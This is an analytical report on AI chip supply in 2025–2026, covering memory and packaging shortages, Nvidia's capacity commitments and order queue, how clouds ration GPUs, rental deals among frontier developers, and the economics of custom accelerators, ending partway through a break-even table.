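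The supplier could also put less memory in each GPU. How much computing power it gets from scarce memory therefore depends on which product it makes:

| GPU | HBM per GPU | H100e per GPU | H100e per 1,000 GB of HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 1 | 12.5 |
| Blackwell | 192 GB | 2.5 | 13 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 288 GB | 2.5 | 8.7 |
| Rubin | About 288 GB | 8.8 | About 31 |

When memory supply limits chip output, switching from Blackwell to Blackwell Ultra cuts the computing power a supplier can ship by a third, while switching from Blackwell Ultra to Rubin multiplies it by 3.5. A new architecture can thus add a lot of compute even if the memory supply doesn't grow, provided that memory makers can produce the HBM4 it needs. This comparison understates Blackwell Ultra's value a little, because its extra memory helps with inference.

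### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Its researchers started from estimated chip sales, added unsold stock at Nvidia and AMD, and converted the total into wafers and memory. They compared those amounts with supply in the months when factories would have used each part.

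The researchers estimated the supply of each input differently. For logic, they divided TSMC's revenue from its 3- and 5-nanometer processes by an estimated price per wafer, then scaled up the result because TSMC has about 90% of the market. For packaging, they used analysts' reports of TSMC's capacity at the end of each year. For memory, they used Micron's figures for the whole HBM market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's full methodology, which uses different assumptions about timing, gives slightly lower shares of 87% for packaging, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic.

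The four designers would buy most of the world's HBM even if it were plentiful, because AI chips are its main use, so their high share doesn't prove a shortage. Better evidence is that SK Hynix and Micron had sold all they could make for the year, and that TSMC's chief executive repeatedly said the same of CoWoS. The shares are more useful for showing how hard it would be to expand. To double their output, the four designers would need roughly another eighth of the world's advanced logic wafers. TSMC could in time divert these from phones and PCs, and Apple alone probably uses more 3-nanometer wafers than all four designers combined. But the world's supply of HBM and advanced packaging would have to nearly double.

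The tightest input changed during 2025:

| Quarter | Four designers' share of CoWoS | Four designers' share of HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

TSMC relieved that shortage by nearly doubling its packaging capacity over the year, but each new Nvidia GPU needed more memory. Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before American export controls took effect that December, so the 64% for late 2024 doesn't mean that a third of the memory was unused. The figures for single quarters are uncertain because a small error in timing moves many parts from one quarter to the next, but the shift in the shortage from packaging to memory matches what the industry reported.

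Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15% and logic's stayed at 13% to 14%. Total component spending grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. If every cost estimate were off in the least favorable direction, memory's share could have fallen from 62% to 54%, but this is unlikely because the amount of memory in each chip rose so much.

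### Shortages in late 2026

Kress said in August 2026 that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further in 2027. She expected Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 75% to 71–72% by the quarter ending in January. Nvidia planned to recover some of the added cost by raising prices, so AI developers will get fewer chips for the same budget.

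Memory makers that switch production to HBM have to make less DDR5, the standard memory in new servers and PCs. *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*, by 李, reports that the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon said at an October conference that HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as the same amount of DDR5. A manufacturer therefore gives up three or four gigabytes of DDR5 for every extra gigabyte of HBM. As DDR5 becomes scarce and its price rises, manufacturers have less reason to switch. Other industries are also affected. Apple raised the prices of its devices in 2026 and cited memory costs, according to a report by The Information that Parekh quotes.

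HBM4 has made supplying memory harder. Memory makers generally keep their yields secret, but a lack of working HBM4 was one reason Nomura cut its Rubin forecast. Stacking makes high yields difficult because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer in a 12-layer stack has a 98% chance of being good, only 78% of stacks work (0.98¹²). If the chance is 99%, 89% of stacks work. That one-point improvement per layer produces 13% more memory from the same wafers.

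Logic capacity is less plentiful than it was. Rubin, AMD's MI350 and Google's TPUv7 all use 3-nanometer dies, so the main designers now compete for the same wafers. Customers had booked all of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity for 2026, according to Live in the Future's *Every AI Chip Needs a $10,000 Package Only One Company Makes*. Nomura expects 75,000 Nvidia cabinets in 2027. If they all contain Rubin, they will hold 5.4 million GPUs. At the dies per wafer and yields in the example above, those GPUs would take about 286,000 wafers, or 16% of the world's 3-nanometer output at the late-2025 rate.

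Substrates are a fourth limit, beyond the three in the model. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in October that they were one of the most serious constraints because Japanese manufacturers have been cautious about expanding. When an analyst asked Huang in August to rank the constraints, he declined and said the entire supply chain was struggling to keep up.

### Why new factories take years

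Chipmaking equipment has to be housed in a cleanroom, where the air is filtered to keep dust from ruining the circuits. Existing cleanrooms have little space left. Rasgon thought the industry could install about $155 billion of new equipment in 2026, well short of forecasts above $200 billion. The first new cleanrooms open in 2027, and most of the added capacity will come in 2028 and 2029. Once a building is ready, engineers still have to install the machines, raise yields and get customers to approve the parts. Patel considers electricity an easier problem because data center owners can install gas turbines or fuel cells on site.

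Manufacturers also have good reason to hesitate before adding capacity. If demand grows 75% a year and a factory takes two years to build, the owner must plan for about three times today's demand (1.75² ≈ 3.1). If demand then grows only 20% a year, it reaches 1.4 times today's level, and more than half of the capacity stands idle. Memory makers face this risk in 2028, when many new lines are due to open at about the same time. Their gross margins reportedly reach 88% to 90%, so they can profit from the shortage without expanding.

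### How Nvidia reserves capacity

A chip designer can take on some of this risk by promising to buy a certain amount for several years, or by paying part of the price before the factory exists. The manufacturer gets a guaranteed customer and sometimes cash for construction, and the designer gets a claim on the output.

Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, "primarily for memory procurement", as Kress said in a statement quoted by Jon Peddie Research. Most of this came from long-term contracts with Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원* (정, 2026). By October the total had reached $390 billion. Shilov's figure of $540 billion includes commitments to customers.

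Nvidia spent about $29 billion on production in the October quarter, judging by its revenue and gross margin. The $390 billion would cover 13 quarters if costs stayed at that rate, but a little under two years if they grew 75% a year. If demand falls, Nvidia will owe money for parts it can't use.

The memory contracts are the largest, but Nvidia is also paying for substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts. In October 2026 it announced agreements with six suppliers of these for capacity that will arrive in 2027 and 2028, according to *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026). Nvidia added to these agreements on November 17. Kinsus will expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia more than 3.5-fold, with production expected to start in the second half of 2027 and full capacity due in the third quarter of 2028. The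 Taiwanese packaging company SPIL will receive billions of dollars from Nvidia and add dedicated capacity by mid-2029. Amkor, an American packaging company, is getting nearly $3 billion under agreements from July and October, some of it as prepayments, to expand in Arizona and South Korea. Samsung Electro-Mechanics will instead improve its existing factories, which is usually quicker.

Smaller chip designers can't easily match such payments. In November, a claim circulated that TSMC had begun to demand cash upfront for orders above a credit limit, which would put smaller designers at a greater disadvantage if true. Crosscheck's fact check *Nvidia's "Circular Financing" and the TSMC Cash Squeeze* (2026) rated the claim unproven.

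### More supply, or less for rivals?

Nvidia describes its agreements as a way to expand manufacturing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that Nvidia's purchasing strategy denies its rivals enough capacity at TSMC and other manufacturers. The right description of an agreement depends on whether it pays for a factory that the supplier wouldn't otherwise have built.

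The memory contracts seem mostly to reserve supply rather than add to it, at least until 2028. Memory makers need little encouragement to expand at current prices, and they can't open many new cleanrooms before then. Nvidia's promises may persuade them to build more capacity for later years, when they fear there will be a glut. The substrate and packaging agreements are more likely to add capacity, because they pay for new lines in industries that have expanded slowly. But much of that capacity is dedicated to Nvidia, so rivals benefit only if Nvidia then needs less from the older lines.

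So far Nvidia has pulled ahead in the queue without stopping its main rivals from growing. Epoch AI's estimates give the following picture of the HBM market:

| Buyer | HBM used in 2024 | HBM used in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $8.4 billion | $24.3 billion | 2.9× |
| AMD, Google and Amazon | $3.7 billion | $7.2 billion | 1.9× |
| Everyone else, or unused | About $6 billion | About $3.5 billion | 0.6× |

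The increase in Nvidia's memory use was almost as large as the growth of the entire market, yet its three rivals also nearly doubled their use. Export controls made this possible by sharply reducing Chinese purchases. That one-time source of extra supply is gone, so the designers now compete more directly for any new supply that memory makers add.

Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging capacity rose from 53% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, and analysts put it at about 60% for 2026, though TSMC doesn't disclose how it divides its capacity. Total capacity is growing quickly, so the amount left for other companies is growing too. Google increased its use of packaging wafers from about 51,000 to 81,000 in 2025, and AMD from 49,000 to 55,000. Demand for one of AMD's main chips was weak and export controls blocked sales of another, so AMD's slow growth isn't good evidence that Nvidia kept it from getting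 capacity.

Google's more recent growth suggests that Nvidia did not shut it out of memory and packaging supply. Epoch AI projected that about 441,000 TPUs would ship in the first quarter of 2026, with a range of 261,000 to 628,000, and estimates that roughly 800,000 shipped in the third quarter. Google and its partner Broadcom must have secured a lot of memory and packaging while Nvidia was reserving all it could. Google might have shipped more without Nvidia's contracts, but there are no public figures on how many orders TSMC or the memory makers turned down.

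### Packaging and memory from other manufacturers

Intel's EMIB technology is the main alternative to CoWoS. It connects dies with small silicon bridges instead of one large sheet of silicon wiring, so each package needs less silicon. According to Live in the Future, a technology site that relies largely on the research firm TrendForce, Google and Amazon are evaluating EMIB for future chips, and SK Hynix is testing it with HBM. MediaTek is designing its AI chips to work with either technology.

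EMIB has a yield of about 90% in tests, but Intel hasn't shown that it can match this in mass production. A new line takes 12 to 18 months to reach high volume even if all goes well. EMIB also carries less data between dies than CoWoS, which makes it better suited to inference chips than to the fastest training chips.

Live in the Future estimates that designers other than Nvidia will lack packaging for 1.1 million chips in 2026. The estimate is probably far too high, because it assumes that one CoWoS wafer yields only three chips. At that rate, the 81,000 wafers Google used in 2025 would have produced 243,000 TPUs, but the site reports that Google deployed about 1.5 million that year.

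A chip packaged by Intel needs as much HBM as one packaged by TSMC. In the example at the start, where memory limited output to 900,000 GPUs, a second packaging supplier would not increase output. It could still help a designer that has memory but can't get enough CoWoS.

New sources of memory would ease the shortage more, but they would take longer to arrive. The Information reported in November that TSMC, at Nvidia's request, had begun drawing up plans to make 3D DRAM, a type of advanced memory. TSMC hasn't decided whether to go ahead, and it would be entering a business in which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have decades of experience.

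## How scarce chips are divided among buyers

If Nvidia can supply only about seven eighths of what its customers plan to buy next year, some will get fewer chips than they want, or get them later. In many markets, a shortage pushes the price up until enough buyers drop out. Nvidia says it doesn't raise prices when demand rises, so it has to choose whom to serve first. Most of its chips go to cloud companies, which then have to choose among their own teams and customers.

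### Selling for less than buyers would pay

At the market-clearing price, buyers want exactly as many chips as the supplier has. If the supplier charges less, buyers want more chips than it has, and it has to ration them.

Suppose a supplier has 80,000 chips and charges $30,000 for each. Four buyers want 40,000 chips apiece:

| Buyer | Most it would pay per chip | Chips it gets in an auction | Chips it gets if the supplier halves every order |
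|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud serving a frontier developer | $60,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Hyperscaler | $50,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Neocloud | $40,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Group of universities | $35,000 | 0 | 20,000 |

In an auction, the price would be between $40,000 and $50,000, and the first two buyers would get all the chips. By charging $30,000, the supplier gives up at least $800 million. The chips are also worth less to the buyers who get them, $3.7 billion in total instead of $4.4 billion.

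Resale can undo that second loss. If the neocloud and the universities sell or rent their chips to the other two buyers, the chips end up with the buyers who would have won them at auction, and the resellers collect $400 million to $800 million that the supplier could have had. So a low price mainly changes who profits from the shortage, unless resale is hard, in which case it also changes who uses the chips.

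In April 2026 Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia doesn't sell to the highest bidder because he considers it a bad business practice and would rather be dependable. He said a customer who gets a quote can count on it even if demand "goes through the roof". That helps customers who plan data centers a year or two ahead. Judging from its position, Nvidia probably has other reasons too, though Huang gave only dependability. Higher prices would push its largest customers to rely more on their own chips, and a long queue of orders makes it safer to promise suppliers $390 billion. Buyers who depend on their place in the queue also have a reason to stay on good terms with Nvidia.

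Nvidia charges less for its chips than buyers would pay, but its gross margin is still about 75%. Epoch AI assumes that hyperscalers pay somewhat less per chip than the average customer, whereas an auction would favor the highest bidders.

Rental prices suggest that many buyers would have paid more. At September 2026 rents, an H100 earned about $20,000 a year after running costs, so a buyer would recover even a $50,000 outlay, including the server and network, in two and a half years. The gap between Nvidia's prices and the market-clearing price probably narrowed in November, when some servers went unsold and rents fell.

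### Nvidia's queue

Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that Nvidia first works out a forecast with each customer, because chips and data centers both take so long to build. The customer then has to place a purchase order, and Nvidia fills orders in the sequence in which they arrive. Huang said Nvidia may serve someone else first if a customer's data center isn't ready or lacks some component. He had said in February 2024 that Nvidia allocates fairly, according to Fortune (2024).

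He also denied a well-known story that Elon Musk and Oracle's Larry Ellison had begged him for GPUs over dinner. He said that the dinner took place, but that they only had to place an order.

The exception for unready sites increases the amount of computing power in use. Suppose Nvidia has 50,000 GPUs for a cloud company whose building won't have electricity for four months. If Nvidia sends them to a customer with a working site instead, the world gains 200,000 GPU-months of computing. The cloud company loses nothing if Nvidia has another 50,000 GPUs for it four months later.

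But a queue like this favors companies that can commit money early and already have power and buildings. A developer without a data center doesn't move up the queue for having better ideas. Nvidia also keeps some discretion, since its own staff decide whether a site is ready and outsiders can't check those decisions.

Estimates of who bought Nvidia's chips give a partial view of the results. Epoch AI combined analysts' estimates with Nvidia's comments on its customers and the hyperscalers' capital spending:

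| Buyer | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue, 2024 | Share, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | About 5% | 7–8% |
| Everyone else | About 47% | About 40% |

The figures for 2025 are less certain, because Epoch AI had few new analyst estimates and mostly adjusted the 2024 shares to fit what Nvidia had disclosed. "Everyone else" also includes Chinese buyers, who bought less because of export controls, so the fall from 47% to 40% doesn't mean that neoclouds' share fell.

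The trend reversed in the quarter that ended in January 2026, when the five hyperscalers' share fell to a little over 50% and Nvidia said that its other customers had led its growth. Sales to other customers kept growing faster than sales to hyperscalers in 2026. Nvidia may have favored these buyers, or they may have ordered more.

### CoreWeave's early access

Many people in the industry believe that Nvidia steers scarce chips to neoclouds so that it doesn't depend too heavily on hyperscalers, several of which design competing chips. According to Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel has argued that Huang is funding neoclouds to create a world with many centers of power.

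Dwarkesh Patel put a version of this to Huang, who rejected it and returned to talking about purchase orders. Earlier in the same interview, Huang had said that CoreWeave and other neoclouds wouldn't exist without Nvidia's support. The two statements are compatible if that support was investment rather than a better place in the queue for chips.

CoreWeave is the main test case, and its early access to Nvidia's chips is well documented. In its stock-market prospectus, quoted in Kindig's *Nvidia, CoreWeave, and Nebius* (2026), CoreWeave said it was among the first to run large H100 clusters and the first cloud provider to make GB200 NVL72 cabinets generally available. At the start of June 2026, it was the first to have a Rubin system running, about two months before Nvidia shipped its first Rubin cabinets for revenue. Nvidia owns part of CoreWeave and has promised to buy computing capacity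 that CoreWeave can't sell.

Kindig infers that CoreWeave's relationship with Nvidia is the key to its early access. CoreWeave says it can put new chips to work for customers as little as two weeks after they arrive, which would also move it up the queue under the rule Huang described. This speed would have helped especially with the GB200, since many data centers lacked the liquid cooling it needed.

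The Rubin system is better evidence of special treatment than the H100 or GB200, because Nvidia had to choose who got the first systems while it had few to ship. But it may have chosen CoreWeave because of CoreWeave's engineers, and one early system is weak evidence of who will get the next hundred thousand GPUs. Settling the question would require knowing when CoreWeave and the hyperscalers placed their orders and when Nvidia filled them, and none of the companies publishes this.

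If Nvidia does favor neoclouds, this has a limited effect on who uses its chips, because large AI companies rent from neoclouds. CoreWeave's two largest customers are Meta and OpenAI. Microsoft has committed about $60 billion to neoclouds, and Meta up to $62 billion. So a GPU that Nvidia sells to CoreWeave instead of Microsoft may still run OpenAI's models or Microsoft's own. But CoreWeave would own the chip and could later rent it to someone else.

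### How clouds choose among users

Cloud companies divide scarce chips among their own teams, a few very large customers and thousands of small ones. In early 2023, Microsoft didn't have enough hardware for its new products based on GPT-4, so it restricted some internal teams' access to hardware in order to run the Bing chatbot and new Office tools, according to The Information.

Holmes and Gardizy reported in *AI Developers Stymied by Server Shortage at AWS, Microsoft, Google* that the shortage also led Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle to limit what they would rent to outside customers. Deccan Herald described waiting lists of up to nine months. The head of Hebbia, a software startup, said his contacts at cloud companies either ignored his requests or put him on a four-month waiting list.

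The same thing happened in 2026, when demand for AI coding tools surged. The Information reported that Microsoft and other clouds were diverting GPUs to internal teams and bigger customers, and that even startups backed by leading investors were struggling to find servers. Longport's *算力“阶级森严”*, a secondhand account, says Microsoft told its cloud staff to expect customers to face long waits until at least the end of the year.

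Digital Today gives the example of Krea, a startup that makes image-generation models. Krea had rented several hundred Blackwell GPUs for six months at $2.80 an hour each, when several clouds were competing for its business. When it wanted more, some salespeople were hard to reach at first, then quoted much higher prices and demanded a three-year commitment. Krea eventually paid 32% more, or about $3.70 an hour. For 500 GPUs in constant use, the increase would cost $3.9 million a year.

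Clouds have good reason to prefer large customers. Five hundred GPUs at Krea's new price bring in about $16 million a year, roughly a thousandth of what Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX in May. Large customers also make it cheaper to borrow. CoreWeave's $8.5 billion loan got an investment-grade rating because it was backed by a long contract with an investment-grade customer, probably Meta. Its next loan, which relied on two customers without investment-grade ratings, carried a higher interest rate. A cloud that fills its data center with startups can expect to pay more interest on the loan to build it.

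Being large doesn't guarantee a developer its chips, because the biggest cloud companies also compete with their customers. Anthropic warned investors in its stock-market prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). These companies can also see how much computing power Anthropic uses, which could help them compete with it.

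Google has the most computing power to divide. Epoch AI estimates Google had the equivalent of about 4 million Nvidia H100 chips running at the end of 2025. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and runs Google's Gemini models for businesses. The other half goes to Google DeepMind and to uses such as content recommendation. On Epoch AI's central estimate, DeepMind's work, including the Gemini models that run in the cloud business, used about 40% of the total.

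Meta owned chips equivalent to about 2.3 million H100s, but had not yet installed all of them. In mid-2025, outside estimates suggested that Meta split its chips about evenly between frontier AI and the recommendation systems behind its feeds and advertising. Mark Zuckerberg then promised his new frontier laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute", so frontier AI's share has probably risen.

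The rationing continues inside the companies that make and use the chips. OpenAI's Greg Brockman has described dividing GPUs among its teams as "pain and suffering", according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia can't sell the GPUs it gives to its own researchers, and Bryan Catanzaro, who leads a large research group there, said that GPUs are scarce even inside the company.

### What the leading developers ended up with

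Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 show the combined result of all these decisions. The table expresses them as shares of the roughly 16 million H100e then running worldwide:

| Developer | Who decides how much it gets | Share of world total (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and other clouds | 11% (8–14%) |
| Google DeepMind | Google | 10% (6–16%) |
| Anthropic | Mainly Amazon and Google | 7% (5–11%) |
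| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | 6% (4–10%) |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX | 4% (3–4%) |

The ranges do not include uncertainty about the world total. If chips took two quarters to install instead of one, only 12 million H100e would have been running, and every share would be a third higher.

The estimates put OpenAI narrowly ahead of DeepMind, but that order could easily be wrong because their ranges overlap almost completely. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is much more certain. An internal OpenAI memo put OpenAI's capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4, a ratio close to the one between Epoch AI's estimates. Anthropic's cloud bill for the year was only a little over 40% of OpenAI's, but its spending may have risen sharply in the last months. SpaceXAI's range is narrow because most of its chips are in two large data centers that outsiders have studied closely.

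Google's cloud business didn't give DeepMind a clear advantage over OpenAI, even though Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and OpenAI owned almost none. OpenAI drew on several suppliers that wanted its business, while DeepMind had to share Google's chips with the company's advertising and search operations and with paying customers, including Anthropic.

### Renting from a rival

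The first division of chips isn't final, because buyers can rent their chips to other companies. Elon Musk called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic" in February 2026, but three months later his company SpaceX agreed to rent it a data center (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*).

The data center, Colossus 1 in Memphis, holds more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs from the Hopper and Blackwell generations. Anthropic planned to use it mainly to answer its subscribers' requests, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. SpaceX moved its own training to the newer Colossus 2 and told investors it wanted to earn money from unused capacity. The agreement also gives Anthropic part of Colossus 2, for a total of about 325,000 GPUs. Under the terms Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month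 through May 2029, and either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

This deal changed the balance of compute between the two developers without adding to the total supply of chips. If SpaceX had handed over Colossus 1 at the end of 2025, Anthropic's compute would have risen by a quarter, from 1.2 million to 1.5 million H100e, and SpaceXAI's would have fallen by half.

In June Google became the second big company to rent computing power from SpaceX. It agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, about $30 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). The deal covers about 110,000 GPUs, according to Fortune (2026). Google already had more AI chips than any other company, but it said it needed "bridge capacity" for Gemini Enterprise, its AI subscription for large businesses, according to Engadget's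 *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month*.

Google agreed to pay more than twice as much per GPU as Anthropic:

| | Anthropic (May 2026) | Google (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | About 325,000 | About 110,000 |
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion | $920 million |
| Cost per GPU-hour | $5.30 | $11.50 |
| Cost per H100e-hour, if the GPUs outside Colossus 1 are all Blackwells | About $3.00 | About $4.60 |

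Newer chips would explain part of the difference, since many of the chips in Colossus 1 are older Hoppers. Google still pays about 50% more for the same computing power under the assumption in the last row. The market was tightening at the time, and Anthropic rented far more GPUs, which may have earned it a discount.

Anthropic's later deals with SpaceX were much larger. By October, Anthropic had signed up for as much as $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates that the agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers everything.

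### What short-term compute cost Anthropic

Resale let Anthropic grow faster than its long-term suppliers could support, but it was expensive. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. About half, $5.0 billion, went to short-term commitments, which the company said cost "significantly more" than similar compute under its multi-year contracts (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*).

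Anthropic's spending on compute rose from 48% of revenue to 58% in one quarter. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on short-term compute and on $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Even without the donation charges, its operating margin fell from 19% to 15% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

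Anthropic didn't disclose how much more it paid, but the amount can be estimated roughly from its accounts. If compute had stayed at 48% of revenue, it would have cost about $8.2 billion, or $1.7 billion less. If the whole difference came from higher prices, Anthropic paid $5.0 billion for compute that would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts, a premium of about 50%. The premium could be lower, because Anthropic may have spent more on research or rented capacity before it had customers for it. It could also be higher, because the company said efficiency improvements had offset part of the extra cost.

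SpaceX probably supplied most of this compute. It reported $5.0 billion of revenue that quarter from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. TechCrunch instead linked the weaker margins to smaller clouds such as Nscale.

Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with chips it leases in dedicated data centers. Until those open, it rents capacity from a competitor under agreements that either side can cancel. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that notice can be given from January 2027 on the first agreement and from March on the second, so Anthropic could lose the first block of capacity by early April. Short-term capacity suits inference better than a long training program, because a developer can move its customers' requests to other chips fairly quickly.

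### Do chips reach their most productive users?

SpaceX's spare capacity suggests that the initial allocation of chips was wrong, at least in hindsight. Musk's AI company, then called xAI, had built one of the world's largest stocks of chips, but within months of the end of 2025 it was willing to rent about half of them to a competitor. Anthropic couldn't get enough compute to serve its customers, after its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

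An auction might well have given the same result, so this case doesn't show that Nvidia should have sold to the highest bidder. When xAI bought most of these chips, it had plenty of money and could have outbid many others, and few people expected Anthropic to grow so fast. xAI was also unusually quick to build data centers, while chips set aside for Anthropic's cloud suppliers might have spent months in storage. Nvidia's rule gets chips running quickly, and resale can later transfer their use to whoever values them most.

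For very large buyers, renting seems to correct the initial division of chips reasonably well. Rivals rent to each other even when their owners are openly hostile, because idle chips lose money. But it took a severe shortage and a high price to move Colossus 1 to Anthropic, and multi-year contracts keep most other chips where they are. At least two fifths of Google's compute may go to uses that neither DeepMind nor any outside frontier developer controls.

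The highest bidder isn't always the most productive user either. A buyer's bid depends on how much it expects to earn and how much money it can raise. Meta can justify buying a GPU that makes its advertising slightly more effective, because the revenue arrives within weeks. A research group whose results everyone can use for free may create more value with the same GPU, but it can't charge for most of it. An auction would therefore give such groups too few chips, and clouds that favor their largest customers do the same.

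### Smaller developers and universities

A shortage hurts small developers in several ways. If rents rise 32%, as they did for Krea, a fixed budget buys 24% fewer GPU-hours. A three-year commitment is even worse for a startup that has money for only 18 months. Many startups also signed two- or three-year contracts during the last shortage, and as these expire, cloud providers can raise the price or give the capacity to someone else.

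Some startups get help from their investors. In 2023, Index Ventures arranged for its youngest portfolio companies to use Oracle's H100s and A100s for free. In 2026, General Catalyst was working on a shared pool of GPUs and negotiating with cloud providers for the companies it funds. Collide, which makes AI agents, chose to buy its own GPUs, which it expects to cost more than renting at first but less over several years.

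University researchers have fewer of these options. They usually have no venture investor to negotiate for them, and a fixed grant buys less computing time when rents rise. A university that owns its chips doesn't have to rent them, but it still has to wait for new ones behind buyers who order thousands at a time. Older chips help less than they used to, because their rents also rose in 2026.

Other uses and long contracts tie up much of the chip supply that the five leading developers haven't taken, so little is left for someone who wants a few hundred GPUs next month. When the market loosened in November 2026, renters on short contracts could benefit first. A startup that had signed a three-year contract in the spring would keep paying the higher price.

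## How chips designed with clouds and AI developers change supply

A buyer with enough money can avoid part of Nvidia's queue by designing its own accelerator. Google has done this for more than a decade, Amazon followed, and OpenAI began testing its first chip, Jalapeño, in 2026. These companies plan the chip, its memory and network, the software and the AI models together so that each suits the others, which the industry calls co-design. Co-design can produce a much cheaper chip than Nvidia's, but the chip takes years to arrive and needs the same kinds of memory and packaging as Nvidia's.

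### From a forecast to a working chip

Co-design begins with a guess about the models people will run several years later. In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Vahdat writes that Google predicted "several years ago" that demand for inference would rise. Google's engineers therefore worked with Google DeepMind on two eighth-generation chips, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference.

The designers then choose number formats. Google added 4-bit arithmetic to the TPU 8t, which doubles the speed of its matrix multiplications (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). The extra speed is useful only if DeepMind's models still work well with 4-bit numbers, so the designers need to know the model builders' plans early.

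Google gave the TPU 8i 384 megabytes of on-chip memory, three times as much as before. It chose this amount to suit the KV cache of reasoning models, the stored results that a model reuses as it generates text.

The network depends on how a model spreads across many chips. Google's training chips sit in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, so data never has to travel more than halfway along each side. In a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the longest route is:

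8/2 + 8/2 + 16/2 = 16 steps

This works well for training, where chips mostly exchange data with their neighbors. A mixture-of-experts model may need to send data between any two chips, so Google arranged TPU 8i chips differently, cutting the longest route among 1,024 chips to 7 steps. Google would have had less reason to do this if it had expected models without experts.

Engineers turn these choices into a circuit layout and send it to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out. They check the first chips for faults and often order an improved version. Programmers write compilers, which translate a model's code into the chip's instructions, and kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation. Server makers then build the cabinets, which data center operators test for reliability.

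Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, give most of the dates for OpenAI's chip:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| OpenAI starts hiring the design team | Mid-2024 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 |
| First chips reach the lab | About May 2026 |
| OpenAI publishes speed tests while the factory makes an improved version | August 2026 |
| First systems answer users' requests (planned) | End of 2026 |
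| Factories make most of the first generation (planned) | Late 2027 |

That is about two and a half years to first use and nearly three and a half to full volume. A new accelerator usually takes two to four years. OpenAI (2026) advertised a much shorter time of nine months from initial design to tape-out. Both accounts can be right if hiring and early planning took the first seven months.

OpenAI partly credits its own models for the speed. But tape-out came only 16 months into a schedule of more than 40 months. If AI had halved the time before tape-out, full volume would have come about eight months sooner, because manufacturing, testing and installation would have taken just as long.

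AI models can change a lot in that time. OpenAI started hiring chip designers a few months before it released its first reasoning model, which writes at length before it answers. Coding agents then changed the work again because they repeatedly reread long documents and earlier steps. Each change altered what makes a good inference chip, because reading a prompt mostly needs arithmetic, while writing an answer mostly needs memory bandwidth.

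OpenAI protects against this by making Jalapeño a general inference chip. Some operators assign reading and writing to separate groups of chips, which is efficient if the balance between the two stays the same. OpenAI does both on the same chips so that none sit idle when the balance shifts. Google took more risk by making two specialized chips, although either can do the other's work. Meta plans to release a new chip about every six months, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Google's TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. That schedule should let Meta correct a bad guess sooner.

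### How many chips repay the design cost

Designing an advanced AI chip costs roughly half a billion dollars, according to industry sources in The Star's *Exclusive-Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (2026). A company recovers that money through the saving on each chip:

break-even volume = design cost ÷ saving per chip

saving per chip = (price of an Nvidia chip × relative speed) − cost of a custom chip

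Relative speed is the custom chip's speed divided by the Nvidia chip's. Suppose an Nvidia chip costs $30,000 and the custom chip costs $18,000, or 40% less. *Nvidia and the Hyperscalers High Stakes Poker Game* (UncoverAlpha, 2026) cites reports that Microsoft aims for a 30% to 40% cost advantage with its own chips.

| Relative speed of the custom chip | Cost of the same work on Nvidia chips | Saving per chip | Break-even volume |
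|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $30,000 | $12,000 | 42,000 |
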